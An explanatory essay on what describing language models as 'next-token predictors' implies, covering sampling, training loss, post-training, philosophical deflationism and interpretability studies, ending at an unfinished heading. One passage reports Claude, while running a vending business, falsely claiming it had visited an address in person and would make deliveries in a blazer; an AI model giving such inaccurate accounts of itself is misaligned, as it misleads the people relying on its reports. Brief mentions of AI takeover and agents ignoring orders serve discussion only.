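# Calling language models "next-token predictors": what the description settles about capability, goals, honesty, responsibility and risk

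## What next-token prediction is and what the phrase can mean

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it performs next-token prediction, which means it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Developers first train a model on this task alone, on an enormous body of text, and then train it further to make an assistant. Because of that history, many people call language models "next-token predictors", often with a "just" in front. People use the phrase to make three different claims, about how developers trained the model, what it outputs and what goes on inside it, and the evidence does not support all three equally.

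### One token at a time

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. When the network runs once on the words "I really like", it outputs only a probability for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 5% for "chocolate" and almost nothing for "therefore". The probabilities add up to one.

A separate and much simpler procedure then picks a token from the list. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature changes how often sampling picks less probable tokens, by raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chosen token joins the text and the network runs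 again on the longer text, so each choice alters the input to every later one. Saying that a chatbot "outputs the most likely next word" is slightly wrong, because sampling often picks a less likely one.

### The prediction loss

Training needs a score for how good a prediction was. The standard score, the prediction loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

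loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose a training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.92. The loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the model had assigned "Paris" only 0.02, the loss would have been −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, some 47 times as large. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right token and rises steeply as the probability of that token approaches zero. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

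*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. Developers start with a network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) are random. The network predicts each token of a stretch of text, a program computes the loss, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the text more probable. These steps then repeat on more text. Developers don't enter grammar or geography by hand, so any regularities the weights come to hold are there because they lowered the loss.

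Companies also use the loss to track progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a later model that had begun to produce new mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and the later model about 47%. The comparison is rough because models that split text into tokens differently get different scores, a problem that Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

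### From base model to assistant

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, which makes it odd to talk to. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later training, a base model may follow a quiz question with another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", instead of answering it, because quiz questions in the training text usually come in lists.

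The journalist Kelsey Piper made the same point with an experiment in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented politician who resigned under fire and then "was elected to Congress in 1887". When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. Given the same request, Anthropic's assistant Claude wrote a mediocre verse that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes.

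Piper's comparison varies two things at once, because GPT-2 is also tiny and old, as Piper concedes. A bigger base model can answer questions if the text makes an answer the likely continuation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, 2021) reprints a test in which other researchers prompted GPT-3, before it became an assistant, about a Russian mercenary group, and the model continued in question-and-answer format for several rounds. So part of the gap between a base model and an assistant comes from size. The rest comes from post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Post-training changes the objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve.

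OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the reason for doing this. It calls the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers now use three main methods to close the gap.

The first step is instruction tuning, in which the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. This is still next-token prediction, because the loss is the one above, computed token by token against a target text. The developer chooses target texts that show an assistant doing its job.

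Reinforcement learning from human feedback no longer uses a target text. The model writes several answers to the same request, people mark which they prefer, and a second, smaller network learns to predict their preferences. This second network scores each answer as a whole, and training adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with a program. For mathematics, *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and the objective is to maximize the expected reward. In programming, the check may be whether the code passes its tests. The model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important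 Reasoning* (2026) notes that the reward depends only on the outcome, not on the reasoning that led to it. Two solutions with almost no wording in common can therefore both earn a 1, and neither contains a "correct next token" against which to score a prediction.

### From letter guessing to "stochastic parrot"

The idea of predicting text piece by piece is much older than these networks. In the main demonstration in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the right letter after each miss. The subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right, and the misses clustered at the beginnings of words, where the line of thought could branch. In a larger test, the first guess was right 60 times in 100 when the subject knew the preceding fourteen letters, and 80 times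 in 100 with a hundred. Shannon wanted to measure how much information English carries per letter, and estimated it at roughly one bit. The loss used to train language models is a related measure, and it is also in bits if calculated with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones.

For decades, the programs that predicted the next word were n-gram models. They used counts of which word sequences occur in a body of text to predict a word from the few before it, usually five or fewer. "Autocomplete" is software that offers to finish a word or phrase as someone types. The term became a put-down when applied to chatbots, and Piper lists "spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program" among the labels people use.

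Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They applied the term to language models for two reasons. Models that did well on tests of language understanding did worse once researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions. And the training data contain only the form of language, with no access to what the words are about, so in their view a model could not have learned meaning from it. The paper is mainly about harm. They argued that people read intention into fluent text and may take it for the words of somebody who answers for its truth when nobody does. The term predates most of the post-training described above, and the models it described were mostly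 what are now called base models.

### Three claims in one phrase

Piper's article responds to a piece in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. That sentence contains several claims, and it helps to separate and name them.

The training claim is that developers trained the model to predict tokens. This is true of pretraining, the first stage. It is true in a weaker sense of instruction tuning, where the model learns to reproduce hand-picked answers. It is false of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a finished piece of work. Saying that Claude or ChatGPT "was trained to predict the next word" therefore describes only the first part of its training.

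The output claim is that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and a procedure picks one, over and over. This is true of standard models at every stage, from base model to finished assistant, but training changes what the probabilities mean. When a base model gives "chocolate" a probability of 5%, that number is a forecast about text that someone else wrote, and it can be well or badly calibrated. Reinforcement learning tunes the model to earn reward, and the 5% becomes the chance that the model itself will write "chocolate". Since the number no longer forecasts anything outside the model, "prediction" now describes only the format of the output.

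The mechanism claim is that prediction from surface statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which, is all that happens between input and output. This is the claim that does the damage when people say "just", and neither of the others implies it. Shannon's experiment is a handy illustration. The subject's task was to guess the next letter, and the subject's output was a string of letter guesses. Yet Shannon explained the guesses by familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Shannon also observed that one could replace the person with a complete list of best guesses, one for each possible run of preceding letters. The person and the list would produce the same guesses by quite different means. (The list is only practical for short runs. With 26 letters and a space, a list covering every run of a hundred characters would need about 10^143 entries, so a program that predicts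 well from long contexts has to be doing something more economical than looking up what it has seen.)

What a trained network does internally is an empirical question, and interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, have begun to answer it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a reply to this debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that prediction is the task that shaped the system, and that the task does not tell you what the system looks like inside.

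### The objection that later training only shifts the predictions

Some of Piper's readers were unconvinced. One commented that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". This reader argued that later training shifts the predicted probabilities, that hidden instructions in the prompt shift them further, and that almost all the information in the model was already in the base model.

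This is correct as a statement of the output claim, and Piper's remark that today's assistants "are not, in fact, simply next-token predictors" blurs that claim. By one measure, the shift from the base model is even small. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper from a team at Alibaba, examines texts written by models after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and measures how far each model's probabilities at each token had moved from those of its base model. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change with one training method, and over 98% with a stricter one. Where the probabilities did move, they mostly moved among tokens that the base model already gave a high probability.

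The word "only" is misleading because a few changed token choices account for most of the difference reinforcement learning makes, at least for mathematics and for models of modest size. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) studied a small model that solved 10.0% of a set of hard competition problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering nine tenths of the gain. Its solutions were also nearly twice as long as the base model's, since each substituted token changed what the base model wrote next. Sharpening the base model's own preferences brought no comparable gain on these problems. Substituting a similarly small number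 of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its score to the base model's level.

The shift can also be widespread or large. Instruction tuning moved the probabilities at far more positions in the Alibaba team's comparison. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that regularly made top choices of tokens to which the base model had given a probability below one in a thousand.

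The objection that training "only shifts the predictions" also doesn't distinguish trivial changes from enormous ones. If a system's output is a probability distribution, any change in its behaviour is by definition a shift in that distribution. Even training that taught a model to play flawless chess would "only shift the predictions".

The reader's other point, that the base model holds nearly all the information, is an empirical claim. Pachocki takes a similar view, writing that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Piper holds nearly the reverse, that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the work done afterwards. OpenAI's loss figures fit neither extreme. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely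 from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, so the predictor itself is improving quickly again. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict equally well, capability still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it adds abilities, but lists many studies on the other side. That dispute is about where abilities come from, so its outcome doesn't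 affect the mechanism claim.

### Deflationary and inflationary descriptions

A deflationary description describes a model in mechanical or statistical terms and offers this as a reason not to apply mental or agential terms to it. "The model outputs a probability for every token" is neutral on its own, but it becomes deflationary when someone adds "so it can't want anything" or "so it doesn't understand". An inflationary description credits the model with beliefs, goals, intentions or agency, as when someone says that a chatbot lied or that an agent decided to ignore its orders.

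In debates about risk, people use deflationary descriptions to dismiss warnings that AI systems might act against human interests, and inflationary ones to support those warnings. In disputes about products, a company can use the deflationary description to excuse a false answer as inherent to the technology, or the inflationary one to suggest that the system acted by itself. The company's critics use the deflationary description to argue that the maker must take the blame because a text generator cannot.

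## The step from "predicts tokens" to "merely predicts tokens"

When people say that a chatbot "just predicts the next token" and so can't reason or want anything, they state a fact and a conclusion and skip what connects them. The full argument runs like this:

1. Token prediction explains everything the model does.
2. That explanation leaves no need, or no room, for reasoning, beliefs or goals.
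3. So the model has no reasoning, beliefs or goals.

Premise 1 is fair if it means the output claim, since a standard model does everything it does by assigning probabilities to tokens. The word "just" stands in for premise 2, usually without argument. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as saying that a language model is "just a statistical algorithm" and "does not think or consider". The first remark is true and the second may be, but the second follows from the first only if statistical algorithms can't think, which is the point in dispute.

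### "Justaism"

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this habit "Justaism" in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024). Aaronson's list of examples begins with GPT being "justa" next-token predictor, a function approximator, a gigantic autocomplete and a stochastic parrot, and ends with the supposed consequence that an AI takeover is "justa science-fiction fantasy". Aaronson objects that this last item concerns a different question. Whether AI will outperform or endanger people is empirical, whether it "truly thinks" is philosophical, and someone could consistently answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter insisted that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilization. The joke is a good reply to anyone who expects a system that doesn't "really" think to have little effect, but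 not to someone who claimed only that the system doesn't think.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish "it's just a next-token predictor" from "it's just a machine". They answer the first claim that, by the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for leaving descendants. They answer the second that machines do lack cognition if it is human by definition, but that biologists learned a good deal by dropping that definition for animals.

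Hussain and colleagues exempt two groups of sceptics from this criticism. Some researchers document particular things that models get wrong, and others, such as the philosopher John Searle, give theoretical reasons why manipulating symbols isn't understanding. Both groups specify what they think is missing, and the criticism applies to people who don't. Hussain and colleagues don't argue that models think.

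### Superfluity and exclusion

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful analysis of premise 2. It examines arguments that try to explain away signs of a mind in a model by citing how developers trained it or how it produces its outputs.

A superfluity argument allows that a mental state could have produced the behaviour, but holds that nobody needs to suppose so because something else already explains it. An exclusion argument holds that a mental state couldn't have produced the behaviour, because the system lacks something that such a state requires. These are the "no need" and "no room" of premise 2. Either can start from training or from mechanism, which gives four combinations:

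| | Superfluity ("no need") | Exclusion ("no room") |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The model describes feelings because its training text is full of such descriptions, so there is no need to suppose it has any. | The model learned from text and never from communicating with anyone, so it can't understand what it writes. |
| **Mechanism** | The model's assertions are token predictions, so there is no need to suppose it believes them. | The model's outputs come from multiplying matrices, without a body, so it can't feel pain. |

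Even a successful superfluity argument only removes a reason to think the model has the mental state. To show that the model lacks the state, a deflationist needs an exclusion argument.

### Do the two explanations compete?

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a superfluity argument works only if the explanations compete (accepting one means rejecting the other) and the deflationary explanation is better.

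It is harder than it looks to show that token prediction and reasoning are competing explanations of what a model does. A neurologist can explain why somebody reached for a glass by tracing nerve signals, and a friend can explain it by saying that the person was thirsty. Most people accept both explanations. Anyone who thinks that token prediction rules out reasoning must either say that nerve signals rule out thirst, as a few philosophers do, or explain why the two cases differ.

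Explanations from training have the same problem. Predicting the next token well after "2 + 2 =" means giving "4" a high probability, so the prediction task is also an arithmetic task. Likewise, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. Predicting a broad body of text involves many such tasks, so "it wasn't adding, it was predicting the next token" treats two descriptions of the same task as if they were alternatives.

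Completing "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't show that a model does arithmetic, because the sum is so common that the model could have memorized it. Larger sums are better evidence, since there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. A model that reliably added such pairs without outside help would need some general procedure. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that nothing about training on prediction implies that a model can't learn reasoning from the examples in its training text. They accept that it may fail to.

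Shevlin, also one of the four philosophers, makes the point about competition with a scheme from the cognitive scientist David Marr. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical system that runs the algorithm. The human temperature sense, for instance, is for detecting when it is too hot or too cold. Its algorithm compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and nerves in the skin, spinal cord and brain run it. All three descriptions are true at once. Shevlin puts matrix multiplication at the level of the algorithm and next-token prediction at the top level, which covers what a system computes and why. A top-level description gives the job but leaves the method open, so "it predicts the next token" can't by itself rule out reasoning as the method.

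Shevlin adds, in the deflationist's favor, that some mental concepts do depend on the method. People with aphantasia, perhaps 4% of the population, report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and counts pain and nausea among them, but considers belief and desire comparatively "shallow". Facts about mechanism might therefore count heavily against a model having pains but hardly at all against it having beliefs.

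### Is the deflationary explanation better?

Suppose the explanations do compete. Deflationists usually favour token prediction for its simplicity, because it explains the behaviour without appealing to beliefs or reasoning. But simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that these aren't. "It's predicting tokens" fits a correct answer, a wrong answer and a page of gibberish equally well, so it doesn't help us predict which one the model will produce.

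They compare this with the Sally-Anne task, a standard test of whether a child can track another person's false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model answers correctly because it can represent what other people believe, it should also pass different tests of the same ability, so this explanation can be tested and could turn out false.

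A deflationist can reply that the deflationary account also makes predictions, for example that the model will fail when someone slightly alters the puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model that predicts tokens could do so through superficial matching or through a general grasp of other people's beliefs. I think this is the most useful result in their paper, because it leaves the deflationist with a respectable position. Superficial matching is a real rival to reasoning, and experiments can distinguish the two, but citing the training objective can't replace those experiments. The inflationary explanation needs testing too, since it is only more informative if its extra predictions come true.

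### The comparison with evolution and the brain

On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the argument that models "just" predict tokens confuses levels, and he explains this by comparing models with people. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction. The genome couldn't hold everything a person needs, such as the vocabulary of a native language, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn by constantly predicting what they will sense next and adjusting when they get it wrong. AI companies couldn't write down everything a model needs to know either, so they gave it a learning algorithm that adjusts its weights after each prediction.

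Alexander argues that in both cases the learning process builds structures that then carry out the task. Somebody solving an equation is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, a model shaped by token prediction need not contain anything like the thought "what will the next token be?"

Alexander admits that the catchiest form of the comparison, which calls people "just survival-and-reproduction machines", is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the company pursuing profit, while next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding.

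The "merely" inference relies on a rule that simple training objectives produce simple systems, and the comparison with people provides a counterexample. The evolutionary half of the comparison is enough for this, so the argument doesn't depend on whether predictive coding is the right theory of the brain.

It doesn't show that language models break the rule as well. Selection for reproduction also produced bacteria and jellyfish, and the old n-gram programs predicted words from counts alone. Hussain and colleagues concede that the environment of human evolution may have been richer than internet text, and that pressures such as competition for resources may have favoured cognition more than text prediction does. They do give one reason to expect some resemblance. People wrote the training text with purposes, and a model that captures those purposes will predict the text better. That is a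 good reason to examine models for a resemblance, but it doesn't prove there is one.

Alexander goes further, writing that the products of learning "look like good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs. This is an empirical claim, and the comparison can't establish it for any particular ability, such as addition or planning. Alexander does cite interpretability research on one task, how Claude chooses where to break a line of text, and allows that some differences between the algorithms of brains and models may matter.

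### Block's lookup table

Deflationists have better arguments than saying that models "just" predict tokens. One comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes an imaginary machine that converses sensibly with nothing inside that deserves to be called thought. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might keep the replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even a clever pun would be one that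 a programmer had already thought of.

Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list of conversations, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. The list would be impossibly long, at about 10^1500 conversations. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was challenging a definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone says.

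Not everybody accepts that the table-lookup machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that software could generate the table automatically from a program that models a human mind. The table would then be an optimized version of that program, and it isn't obvious that optimizing would remove the intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, whatever its inner processes. Even if McDermott is right, you can't tell from a good conversation alone what produced it.

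No language model can be Block's machine. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro compares the size of Llama 3.1 70B with the size of its training text. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes and the text at least 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't store all its training text, let alone every possible conversation, though Gilestro stresses that it can still memorize particular passages.

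Block also suggested a machine that would combine a smaller table with "a bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning users' keywords into questions. The deflationist should prefer this version, because comparing file sizes won't reveal whether a model runs on remembered passages plus tricks.

Block's argument is also a problem for deflationists. If inner processing matters, anyone who denies that a model reasons needs to know something about that processing, which "it predicts tokens" doesn't describe. Block thought that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own even though humans designed it, just as people have their own intelligence even when their parents did much to produce it.

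### Learning without a listener

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender and colleagues, makes an exclusion argument. The paper argues that there is no communicative intent behind a model's text and that the model has no picture of what its reader is thinking, because its training "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as a contrast between two ways a system can come to produce coherent text. It can learn to predict words, or it can live among speakers and have to work out what they mean, and on this argument only the second gives it understanding.

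They also recall a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows the appeal of this. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. It has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to depict anyone, so the line isn't a picture of Churchill, however good the likeness. (The parallel with language models is loose. The ant's line resembles Churchill by accident, whereas a model's sentences about Churchill are often accurate because people who knew about Churchill wrote the training text.)

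Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent what writers intend and what readers think, because this helps it predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, they argue, makes this more likely by rewarding answers that people are likely to prefer. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently what kind of history a system needs in order to understand.

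These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Researchers can look for a model of the reader's mind inside a language model, so that part of the claim could turn out false. Communicative intent is harder to detect, because a system might represent everyone else's intentions and have none itself. If meaning something by one's words requires a history of taking part in conversation, the argument still holds for pretraining, which doesn't supply that history. Post-training complicates the matter because people judge the model's own answers.

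### Reports of feelings

The claim that mental explanations are superfluous is most convincing when a model says that it is happy, sad or in pain. Human writing is full of such statements, so a system trained on it would produce them whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that here the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the explanation from feelings.

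Shevlin explains why the point about levels does not help in this case. Token prediction and reasoning can be two descriptions of the same process at the same time, but training on human reports is an earlier cause of the model's reports. If that training is enough to produce them, it would be a coincidence if they were also true. The argument is also hard to turn against people, who learn their words for feelings through bodily contact with the world and one another.

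Models sometimes describe states they can't be in. When Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model wrote that it had visited an address in person and would make deliveries wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

The argument discredits only one kind of evidence that models have feelings, so it doesn't show that they have none. It also doesn't apply to most abilities. A system can write "I am sad" without being sad, but to keep getting new sums right it must have some way of finding the answers.

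### Shevlin's three frameworks

Leaving consciousness aside, Shevlin sorts the positions in this debate into three frameworks, which differ on whether models have mental states and whether users should talk as if they do. On the "mindless machines" view, models have no mental states and users should not talk as if they do. On the "mere roleplayers" view, models have no mental states, but talking about their beliefs and goals helps users anticipate what they will do, much as it does with characters in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, models have beliefs, desires and intentions in a thin sense, and perhaps little else.

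The "just" argument is a common reason for holding the mindless-machines view, and it fails for the reasons above. The roleplay view is a better option for a deflationist, who can then accept that mental vocabulary helps predict what a chatbot does. But it is hard to explain on this view why the vocabulary helps. A fictional character behaves predictably because an author or actor with a mind makes it do so, and on the roleplay view there is no such mind behind the chatbot.

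One answer is that the model combines patterns of human behaviour from its training text. Shevlin likens this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of the earlier work. The comparison fits base models, which drift from voice to voice. Shevlin thinks it fits current assistants less well, because they keep a stable character while searching the web, absorbing new information and working with other agents. A deflationist could still attribute that stability to post-training, but would then have to explain what post-training added to the model to fill the actor's role.

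Whether models count as minimal agents depends on what a belief is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them explains its behaviour well. Language models easily meet this standard, but so do chess computers, and many people find it absurd to say that a chess computer has beliefs. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that beliefs are internal representations with a particular structure, which no amount of suitable behaviour guarantees. Shevlin proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely it feeds into other reasoning. A chess program's "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject people write about. Treating belief as a matter of degree makes the question more tractable, since researchers can measure responsiveness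 to evidence without first agreeing on a theory of belief.

### Denials that no evidence could change

Gilestro accuses some sceptics of holding a view that no observation could refute. They decide in advance that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, and when it does something that would count as intelligent in a person, they call it imitation. Gilestro's main contemporary example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that language models process only the form of text, so they have none. If nothing a model does could count as evidence that it processes meanings, then no behaviour could refute this conclusion. Gilestro asks sceptics to name, in advance, a test that somebody could run and that would also count for a human or an animal, and then to accept the result.

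A claim that no evidence could overturn may still be true, and philosophers are entitled to define understanding so that it requires a body or a certain history. But such a claim doesn't help predict what a model will do, so it's no reason to worry less about risk. Gilestro's demand should also apply to people who credit models with beliefs but don't say which failures would change their minds.

The bare argument that a model predicts tokens and so doesn't reason fails this test, because its premise would be true whatever mechanism the model used. The claim that a model only matches surface patterns passes. Researchers can investigate it by testing the model on unfamiliar variants of a task and by using interpretability research to study what it computes on the way to its answer. They can also investigate the claim that a model has no representation of its reader by looking for one, altering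 it, and seeing whether the answers change to match.

Exclusion arguments about meaning and pain also need independent support for the theory that meaning requires conversation or that pain requires a body. Evidence about a model's reports of feelings would be useful if it showed that a report depends on a particular internal state and changes when researchers change that state. This would show that the model can report on its own workings, but would leave open whether it feels anything.

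## What interpretability research finds inside the predictor

Interpretability researchers can look inside a network to test the mechanism claim that a model predicts using only surface statistics. They have found cases where it is false, including a small model that works out the position on a game board and a commercial one that picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. They have also found models that predict very well without learning the laws behind what they predict. One of the researchers' main tools gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try it on.

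### Probes and interventions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the values in every list. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position separately, using units called neurons. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations. They can record all of them, so the difficulty is working out what they represent.

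The simplest tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. A laptop's heat similarly carries information about what the laptop is doing, but its programs don't depend on that heat.

An intervention can test whether a model uses the information its activations seem to carry, which a probe alone can't show. Researchers change the activations that supposedly stand for something and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If they alter the activations that supposedly mean "Texas" so that they mean "California", and the model then names California's capital, the model was using those activations as the researchers thought.

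Even so, researchers can easily find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, and even some causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An intervention is therefore most convincing when it predicts a specific new output that random damage would be unlikely to cause.

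### The Othello board

The best-known early test used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in a game from the earlier moves, each given as a token naming a square. They gave it no board or rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

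Researchers used probes to read from the network's activations which squares on the board were empty and which colour of disc lay on each of the others. They then changed the activations to represent a disc as the other colour, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A program that stored only which moves tend to follow which would have had no representation of the board to change.

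Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network represented discs more simply as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, than as black and white. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes for the two versions give different results. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong quantity.

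### From Dallas to Austin

The Othello network was tiny and handled only one game. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The model's individual neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to imitate its MLP layers using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Some features respond to a particular word and others to a broader concept, such as Texas.

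The team then used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. For one prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then drops the weak contributions. The researchers group similar features to produce a diagram of the substitute network's computation. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers test it by intervening on that model.

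"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's diagram of the computation, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests that the model doesn't rely only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

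Suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and substituted them for the Texas features while Haiku processed the Dallas prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The Dallas prompt mentioned neither California nor Oakland, so the intermediate step helped determine the answer.

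Haiku's diagram also included a shortcut, with direct links from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Recall and inference can both contribute to a single token, so "does it reason or does it remember?" is a poor question to ask about this answer.

In a related experiment that bears more directly on surface form, the team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the diagrams that the languages shared, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Swapping "small" for "hot" also worked in all three languages. A French and a Chinese sentence have almost no tokens in common, so statistics about which tokens go together within a language would not produce these results.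 However, the synonym swap took effect only at about four times the normal activation, and English seemed to be the model's default output language.

### A rhyme before its line

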